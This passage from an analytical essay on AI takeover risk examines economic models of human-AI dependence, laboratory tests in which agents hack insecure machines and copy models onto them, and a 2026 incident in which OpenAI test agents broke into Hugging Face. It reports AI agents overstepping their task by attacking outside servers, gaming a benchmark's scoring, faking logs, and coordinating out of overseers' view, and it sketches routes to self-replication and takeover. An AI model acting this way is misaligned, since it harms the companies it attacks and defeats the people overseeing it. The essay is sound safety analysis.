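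Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thought it might take the rest of humanity decades to get the chip factories working again. Cotra answered that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this kind of work, and that more capable systems would learn unfamiliar tasks faster by trial and error.

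Lee's caution is reasonable, because he saw sidewalk delivery robots and self-driving cars spread much more slowly than he had expected. But both technologies had to win over customers and regulators in public places. A chip factory is a private building whose owner can't meet demand, so I expect automation to come sooner there than on the streets. The mines, power lines and repair work that the factory depends on seem more like Lee's examples, though.

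A weaker form of independence may matter more for a takeover. Cotra and Lee discussed an AI that made all the important decisions and directed human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace people. Cotra thought a few thousand workers might be enough, with robots doing the rest. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because someone has to be present at each mine and each broken cable. On that estimate, an AI would need the cooperation of something like a whole country, and Lee hoped people would not put up with being directed this way.

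Robots built for ordinary purposes could also reduce an AI's need for human helpers. RAND has warned that a software update may one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. The AI's ability to act in the physical world without people would then depend partly on computer security, though it would still be limited by what the robots could physically do.

### Whether being needed protects people

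An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive, and people can threaten to stop working. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) contains a proof about how much this protects them. Mutualism is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners.

Mohseni treats humanity and the AI as two parties dividing one unit of resources. People receive a share *x* and the AI keeps the rest. The AI cares only about its own output. It produces κ per unit of resources as long as people receive at least x̄, the share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they receive less, its productivity falls to θκ, where θ is a fraction between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 the AI depends on people completely, and at θ = 1 it does not need them. The share people need to be as well off as they were before AI is *x*ₕ.

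If the AI keeps everything, it produces κθ. If it gives people a sufficient share *x*, it produces κ(1 − *x*). Sharing is better for the AI only when 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so it will never give up as much as 1 − θ. A division that leaves both sides better off therefore exists exactly when:

max(x̄, *x*ₕ) < 1 − θ

Suppose people need a 25% share to be as well off as before, and 20% is enough to keep them working. An AI that could produce 60% of its full output alone would give up any share below 40%, so both sides can gain. An AI that could produce 80% alone would give up less than 20%, leaving people worse off. Capability, κ, cancels out of the calculation, so the result depends on how much the AI would lose by doing without people.

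The second part of the theorem adds the damage people could do to the AI if they failed to reach an agreement, measured as a fraction of its full output. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as before only if its dependence on them plus this damage exceeds the share they need. If the AI doesn't depend on people at all, the damage alone must exceed that share. The same damage becomes a smaller fraction of output as the AI grows more productive.

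Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that greater capability will bring greater independence. If the economy keeps creating tasks that only people can do, the dependence may not end. The theorem is also about whether people are better off, a much higher standard than survival. An AI that could achieve its goals without taking anything from people might leave them alone.

Even a dependent AI might not treat people well, because the theorem shows only that a good bargain exists. With enough bargaining power, the AI could pay people just enough to keep them working. Mohseni also shows that if several identical groups can provide what the AI needs, it can make them compete until each is no better off than it would have been without a deal. Even if the AI needs people as a whole, one electricity company's refusal to supply it achieves little if another company will.

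Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic, although his AI also gives no weight to human welfare. In one version of his model, it is too strong for any government to punish and people have nowhere to flee. It wants zinc, which people produce. If it steals everything, it gets a large amount *S* at once but only a small amount *s* in each later period, because people no longer have much reason to produce. If it taxes them, it gets a moderate amount *T* every period. Its patience is a number δ between 0 and 1, the value it puts on income one period later relative to income now. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when:

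δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If stealing brings 100 tonnes now and 10 in each later period, while taxing brings 40 every period, the AI will tax as long as its discount factor δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software with backups has no natural lifespan, but an AI that expects its developer to retrain or replace it soon may be impatient. In his framework, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI is impatient.

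This argument counts against extinction but hardly against takeover. Thompson's patient AI is a "rational autocrat", and he accepts that the same logic covers an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy because healthy people produce more. His result also depends on human output being worth taxing. If robots could mine the zinc more cheaply, the AI might do better by replacing the miners. Thompson treats a self-sufficient AI separately, suggesting that it would have little reason to steal and that people might pay it to limit any harm it caused. But payment works only if people own something the AI wants and can't simply take.

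A third model, from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), gives a similar result about human survival. It assumes that AI systems spread by being good at getting copied, and that shared failures sometimes disable many of them at once. If only people can restore the failed systems, a shrinking human population can restore fewer of them, so the number of AI systems falls and they do less harm. Under these assumptions AI can't drive the human population to zero, though it can still leave people much worse off. This protection disappears once AI systems can repair themselves and grow without help.

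Arguments that go straight from computers, money and helpers to extinction therefore overlook an AI's dependence on people. That dependence is only an obstacle to a takeover, and how big an obstacle depends on how many people the AI would need and whether they could refuse together. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, alongside the usual tests of capability. Cotra asks how many people would have to keep working to sustain a given population of AI systems and how specialised their skills would have to be, which would be easier to quantify.

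## Laboratory tests of self-replication on insecure computers

Bengio and Karnofsky both assumed that an AI could copy itself onto other people's poorly secured computers, but neither tested this. Researchers have since tested parts of the assumption by building insecure machines in a laboratory and instructing AI systems to self-replicate, which means placing a working copy of themselves on another computer. The tests measure how often a system succeeds on machines the researchers chose, so they can't be used to estimate how many such machines exist elsewhere.

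The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, developed an early test of self-replication in 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's control, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping those copies running for long periods. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models could do many of the parts and were improving rapidly. They scored each part separately, so the results couldn't show whether a model would complete them all in a single run.

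### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a test of the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues). The researchers put an agent on one machine and a deliberately flawed web application on another. They told the agent to break into the second machine and install a complete AI system there, then left it to work alone. A run counted as a success if the new system answered a request.

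The Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models run on computers that their developers control, so an agent using one can't reach its weights. The researchers gave those agents the weights of the largest Qwen model to install instead, so no Claude or GPT model copied itself. When Claude succeeded, a second computer was running Qwen.

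| Model | Weights copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
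| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters, or weights. Air and colleagues report rates that exclude refusals, which is reasonable for measuring what a model can do when it attempts the task. The exclusion affects GPT-5.4's rate most, because it refused more than half the time. They found that the refusals were inconsistent and depended on the task's wording, so a determined person could probably get round them.

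The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% within about nine months, and that of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% in seven months. With only 36 runs, the later figures are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4. Chance can't explain the rise in either family. Air and colleagues' claim that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model "matches" GPT-5.4 is harder to accept, because the two models had different tasks, with Qwen installing a much smaller set of weights.

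The older models were already good at breaking in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs and GPT-5 in 45 of 47, yet between them they produced only two working copies. Newer models were better at moving very large files and getting AI software running on an unfamiliar machine, so the experiment is mostly a test of installation. The targets were too easy for the results to show much about how well a model would do against a typical server. Customers pay for this kind of installation work, so developers have good reason to keep training models to do it.

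### One copy and a chain of copies

To spread, a system must make copies that can copy themselves. Air and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-122B. They saved the state of machines where a copy was already working, then had that copy attack a new target with a different flaw. The success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

Each rate is a share of the attempts at that link in the chain, leaving out refusals. The 6% is the chance that a working second-generation copy produces a third, and the chance of getting all three from a single start is much lower. If each link gets one attempt, and success at one link doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, we can multiply:

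0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

If each copy made only one attempt, about one start in 1,000 would produce a chain of three. But a copy can retry after a failure. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That gives 88%, 61% and 46% for the three links, and raises the chance of completing the chain to about 25%.

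Treating repeated attempts as independent can overstate the chance of success. A badly installed copy may fail every time for the same reason, and an owner who notices the first attempt can block the rest. The number of copies grows only if each one makes, on average, more than one other before somebody removes it. At a 6% success rate, that takes about 17 attempts on suitable machines. Air and colleagues report that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts might take 9 to 17 hours. They cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, so a shortage of suitable machines could limit the copies more than a shortage of time.

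The researchers also ran one chain without saved states, on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself three times in a row in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers stopped it. This shows that an unaided chain is possible when vulnerable machines with the right hardware are available at each step. One chain isn't enough to estimate how often it would work.

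### A worm in a simulated company

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. Earlier worms such as WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop them by fixing a known list of flaws. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* whether an AI agent could run a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine.

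Their test, published in June, used a network that imitated a company's. The network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, and the researchers planted at least one flaw in each. In each of 15 runs, they released a single agent and left it alone for seven days. The agent used a downloadable model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. Several times, the agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so the team checked the machines directly instead of relying on its logs.

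In the run that Guan and colleagues present as representative, the worm spread from one machine to 27 hosts over five generations of copies, which was better than most runs. On average, the agent correctly identified flaws on 31.3 of the network's 33 hosts, took control of 23.1 and placed a copy on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The researchers also say that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure matches the share of hosts with correctly identified flaws that it took over. The share of all 33 hosts would be 70%.

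The 88% replication rate applies only to machines the worm had already taken over, and single attempts to take control succeeded only 44% of the time. The researchers also gave the agent ready-made tools that did much of the installation. Without them, the agent kept making mistakes when setting up its software on unfamiliar systems.

In these runs, the worm copied the software that directs the attack but not the AI model. To run many experiments at once, the researchers kept the model on a shared pool of 30 GPUs, and every copy sent its queries there. They separately tested whether the agent could install the model as well, using machines that had their own GPUs and that it had been given control of in advance. The agent installed the model and launched a copy that used it in 68.8% of 32 attempts. On the same machines, it made a copy without its own model in 93.8% of attempts. The 68.8%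 figure is the relevant one for an AI trying to survive the loss of its original computers, because a copy that depends on a model elsewhere stops working when that model does.

The worm also spread more slowly than it would have if every copy had made further copies at a steady rate. Growth would then have been exponential, but it was roughly linear and then slowed. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the size of the network and the difficulty of the remaining hosts. Their figures support the second explanation. The average success rate per host was 52 to 55%, higher than the 44% for all attempts together, because a few difficult machines accounted for many of the failures. Another attempt on a machine where several had already failed was therefore less likely to succeed than the 44% suggests.

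The shared pool probably helps explain the straight line. Attacking one host took hundreds of calls to the model, and each experiment could make only about ten calls at a time, however many copies it contained. A worm that captured its own GPUs might speed up as it spread. It might also be slower at the start, when it had only one machine to run the model on, and the researchers acknowledge that their timings may be optimistic for that reason.

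Three of the hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The agent used published descriptions of those flaws to take control in 41 of 67 attempts, so a model can exploit flaws that are newer than its training data.

### Easy targets and absent defenders

Both teams made their machines vulnerable on purpose. Each of Palisade's targets had one simple flaw and kept login details where real applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. The worm had to find its own targets, but every machine on its network was vulnerable and could connect to all the others. On a real company's network, it would have to search for a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones, and most of its attempts might fail.

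Nobody was defending the machines either. One expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that a rogue AI would soon be impossible to stop, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. His experiment can't support that claim for computers that people maintain and watch. But agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, two months later, so it doesn't follow that defenders would have stopped the agents in the laboratory.

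Experts disagree about how visible such copying would be. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that replicating a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". Palisade's largest Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and experts told Live Science that transfers on that scale would look suspicious on a monitored network. Air and colleagues answer that organisations that run AI routinely move files of this size. The objection is strong for an ordinary office but much weaker for a data centre full of GPUs, which would be the most useful place for an AI to copy itself.

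The worm made no attempt to hide, and Guan and colleagues left out features that would have helped it do so. It left regular traces a monitoring team could look for. The researchers argue that a future attacker could tell the same kind of agent to conceal itself. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Both experiments also measured only capability, because the agents had been instructed to spread. Air and colleagues report that the UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, even as the success rate on them rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues provoked such behaviour in a 2024 experiment. Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It did so in 0.5% of trials in the control condition.

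While success rates were rising, two leading developers gave self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic had listed it among the abilities that would require stricter safeguards, but removed it by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it can no longer delay a model's release. Both changes make outside tests like these more important, and neither shows that the ability is harmless or rare.

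### Which insecure computers could run a model

Most insecure computers, such as old office servers and security cameras, could not hold the models in these experiments. The largest Qwen model ran on two H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the smaller ones and the worm's model each needed one chip of similar capacity. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that have suitable GPUs, can be reached from the internet and have a flaw the model can exploit. They say only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have such GPUs, but they give no count and did not test whether a model could find them.

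Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that it shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them with enough memory for their model. They call this a lower bound on the number in use, but we can't tell from it how many are poorly secured. Many of those chips sit in large facilities whose owners paid tens of thousands of dollars for each one and have reason to monitor how it is used. Bengio's and Karnofsky's arguments depend on how many GPU machines a given model could enter and keep using unnoticed.

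The most capable models need far more memory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill more than 60 chips with 80 gigabytes each. An AI of that size trying to spread might have to send out a weaker model, as Claude did in Palisade's test. The weaker model would then have to continue the chain of copies with a lower success rate, and it might not share the first model's goals.

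Insecure computers without GPUs are still useful to an intruder. On these machines, the worm was designed to send its questions to a model on a stronger machine and to use the weaker one to reach others nearby. A model running on a few captured GPUs could therefore direct copies of the worm on many ordinary computers. To stop it, defenders would have to find all the captured GPUs, but they could ignore most of the other infected computers. An AI that could pay a hosting company and pass its checks might not need to steal anything, since one of the smaller Qwen models runs on a machine that costs $1 to $2 an hour.

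*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic researchers used no data-centre chips, only the sort of cheap device that often has poor security. They split a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 needed at least 800,000 tokens to match a person's working day. The boxes would take more than three weeks to produce that many, and their model is much less capable than GPT-5.

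Hijacking a large number of devices provides less computing power than one might expect. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the researchers' calculation that two million hijacked devices, about as many as one real criminal network reached, would supply as much computing power as roughly 40 H100 chips. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Copies running on devices in people's homes would be very hard to switch off, but they could not do much of the work that Karnofsky's argument depends on.

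Zhou and Freeman also tested replication on eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got a working model onto all eight in four of five trials and onto seven in the other. As in Palisade's test of Claude, it installed a different model instead of copying itself. The installed model had only 8 billion parameters. Models small enough to plausibly run on such devices could do many of the steps but could not complete the whole process. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, and thought the number of infected devices might then double every few days.

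Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the devices required no password and that the researchers had told the programs to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." The researchers concede much of this. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that they call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Saxton then put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls his house lights and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to operate, but it tried to switch on a garage light that doesn't exist.

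## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, whereas in the laboratory tests of self-replication, researchers built the vulnerable machines and told the agents to attack them.

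Most of the public evidence comes from two reports released on 26 August. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and an independent one is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but they had to agree with OpenAI on which questions to examine, and OpenAI could remove confidential details.

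The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, many of them millions of tokens long, far more than they could read. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators say these agents made mistakes, and they can't rule out that the model misled them.

### How a test became an attack

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough access to reach the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed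 with one another.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on an internal service that the agents shared, and others found it and replied. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its safeguards switched off.

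Within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it, Cotra said in an interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra*). They could have passed by submitting those flags, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check this. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the check, and some began searching Hugging Face for records that might show how the scoring worked.

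On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next day, agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in the company's software to run their own commands on its servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in total.

Wijk and colleagues tried to determine the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Their AI-assisted analysis found that 97 had expressed interest in the scoring program. About 60 mainly wanted to understand it, and about 30 others mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. They did not have time to check these classifications carefully. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were trying to obtain test solutions. In its August account, OpenAI still called the search for solutions a primary driver,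 but added that many agents already had the right flag and continued because of what they expected the scoring program to check.

### Damage, discovery and response

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data, part of which they copied to public pages. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system.

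The damage could have been much worse. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruders tampered with the public models or datasets, and says the company's published software was clean. One agent could have deleted or restarted servers but did not, citing the ethical risk. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

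According to OpenAI, the agents used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read information from the remaining two. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and worked from there. Modal says they did not compromise its own platform.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, using AI-assisted software that sorts security alerts, and shut the agents out on 13 July. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had done it but not whose they were. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

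OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the old message board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

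OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, an advantage no monitor would have had in early July. And the June alert did reach people, who let the test continue.

Hugging Face repaired the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It had trouble using commercial AI models to analyse the intruders' 17,000 recorded actions, because the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, the downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines.

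OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym and had shut down the research model completely by the end of July. It also paused some training of models meant for release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in this kind of training. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

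### Insecure computers and exposed credentials

Hugging Face had a security team and working defences, so the break-in is much better evidence about real computers than Palisade's results against easy, unmonitored targets. But it is only one company, and an unusually exposed one. The writer Martin Alderson, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that Hugging Face has a very large number of interfaces that run models and code from strangers. Most companies rarely need to run a stranger's program, so we can't assume that the same agents would have got into a bank as quickly.

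Part of the problem was that people had left credentials where anyone could find them. OpenAI's report counts 14 Hugging Face credentials in one public dataset, all for accounts that could change material on the site. Wijk and colleagues mention only two working ones, and neither report explains the difference. Agents in other OpenAI training runs had already used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May and found six more on 26 May.

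An exposed credential takes little skill to use, and it works until it expires or somebody cancels it, even if the company repairs every flaw in its software. A company could measure this kind of insecurity fairly directly by counting its working credentials that are in public view and recording what each one allows and how long it stays valid. Neither report gives such a count for the whole internet.

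The exposed credentials alone would not have been enough, because they opened only ordinary users' accounts. The agents also had to find flaws that Hugging Face did not know about, and they then used other credentials they found inside. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that once the agents could run commands, they relied mainly on these internal credentials. It recommends giving each credential as few permissions as possible and making it expire quickly, which security teams recommended long before AI agents existed.

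In other tests, OpenAI's models used exposed credentials to get into a few more accounts on outside services. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in, but its review was still under way.

### Did the agents gain anything that lasted?

The reports don't show the agents gaining lasting computing power outside OpenAI. Hugging Face's servers carried out the agents' commands, but the models behind the agents kept running on computers that OpenAI controlled. Neither report describes an agent copying a model's weights to Hugging Face or starting a model there, and neither specifies whether the servers had GPUs that could have run one. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the full extent of the security breach, so the absence of these details from their report is weak evidence that nothing more happened.

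Hugging Face removed the agents about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, much faster than the ten-day median that Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intruder. But Hugging Face had some luck, because at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process probably ended these runs, but they don't know what it was.

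The agents' access lasted longer inside OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July they returned to the company's own systems and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the internal service. This is the closest either report comes to describing a lasting gain, because one group's access was still useful to another group days later. Responders began stopping the runs on 19 July and soon removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The reports do not describe the agents using the cluster to run extra copies of themselves.

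Neither report describes an agent earning, stealing or spending money. The agents had little need for it, because OpenAI was already supplying their computing power and they used free services and other people's accounts for everything else. The incident is therefore almost no evidence about how easily an AI could get money. The case of an agent that mined cryptocurrency is more relevant to that question.

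The agents got very little human help. Some of them asked for access to private datasets, and a few of these requests succeeded, though Wijk and colleagues do not say whether a person or a program approved them. One agent chose to make its request from a stolen account that looked well established, because approval seemed more likely that way. Another found that it could send email and asked on the message board for consent to write politely to the owner of a dataset. A different agent refused because this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea.

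OpenAI's staff arguably helped the agents most, by keeping the tests running after several warnings. The staff had not understood what the agents were doing, and no agent had persuaded them to continue. An AI that needs people to leave it alone could benefit as much from such a misunderstanding as from persuasion.

### Many agents, many mistakes

Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together achieved things that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. The group developed rules about who could use shared resources and when, and some agents later began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. Agents also took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but would give the others useful information. Many of these agents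 had already concluded that they would fail, which made the sacrifice smaller.

The investigators also describe much confusion among the agents, which overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Others confidently gave wrong explanations for why their machines kept restarting. Several seem to have crashed their own runs while experimenting. Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. The most serious mistake was about the scoring, since the break-in could not have improved any agent's result.

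These weaknesses would seriously hinder an AI carrying out a long secret plan. They mattered less here because hundreds of agents were trying different things, and one success was enough for all of them. Karnofsky's argument relies on the same advantage of numbers. But every extra agent also produced more traffic that someone could notice, and the volume of the agents' activity had already caused an outage in early July.

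The agents made some effort to hide what they were doing, mostly from the scoring program. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain false records of commands. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though they may have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false records in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors use a different set of logs.

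Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But in all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

### A warning about AI or a badly run test

In a personal post the same week as the reports, Cotra compared the incident with the cheating that researchers had publicly documented six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent altering a test or opening a file of answers. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50%" of the way from those cases to a complete takeover by AI, along a route that begins with AI agents taking over the AI company itself.

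Her reasons concern the agents' inclinations more than their hacking skill. Far more agents were involved than in earlier cases, and they cooperated, pursued more ambitious aims over a longer time and put more effort into deception. She argued that another jump of the same size could motivate agents to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside the company. She thought agents would probably be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

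Cotra thought a takeover could plausibly follow. The hidden agents could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while staff handed more of their work to AI. If governments and armed forces depended on the company's systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power. She also doubted that people would get another warning this clear, because later agents might hide better and companies might play down what they found. Platformer reported that her post was one of two accounts that renewed debate about whether lawmakers should do more to slow the development of the most advanced models.

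Cotra's "more than 50%" is an estimate of distance, not probability, and nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. It is best read as her judgement that a very large change had happened in six months. The first stage of her route has some support, since agents gained administrator access at OpenAI and built on what others had left behind. The later stages depend on how companies and governments behave. July's events provide little evidence about that, though OpenAI did shut down the model and pause some of its training after this incident.

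Her route also depends much less on the outside world than the one in Karnofsky's 2022 argument. Agents hidden inside an AI company would already have its computing power, so they would not need to break into other people's computers or earn money. They would need people to keep trusting them and newer models to adopt their aims. The agents of 19 July did continue the work of earlier agents that ran on a different model, but both groups were taking the same test and had the same reason to cheat.

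Other commentators see the break-in mainly as an engineering failure. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem. He also objects to writers who describe the agents as giddy or self-sacrificing, and would prefer the dry style of an air-crash report. The SANS article says the attacker's moves were familiar and only its speed and autonomy were new.

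OpenAI's findings give this view a good deal of support. The company had given very persistent agents impossible tasks and a service for contacting one another, but not the safeguards that its customers' agents have. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, giving agents the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack computing infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Better isolation, or removing the impossible tasks, might well have prevented the attack.

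The behaviour had begun before this test, in training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent that was supposed to fill in a spreadsheet tried to break through its restrictions to reach some files it needed. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a protein database left a note asking other agents for it. OpenAI also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. A better test would not have removed the agents' tendency to behave this way, though it would have given them less opportunity to do so.

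OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and called it a "warning shot". Some critics think the company has not gone far enough. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that OpenAI regards the problem as mostly prosaic and that its report includes almost none of the agents' reasoning.

The main disagreement is about what more capable agents would do in a better-secured setting. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research can't settle this, because its agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

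## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and the speed of repair

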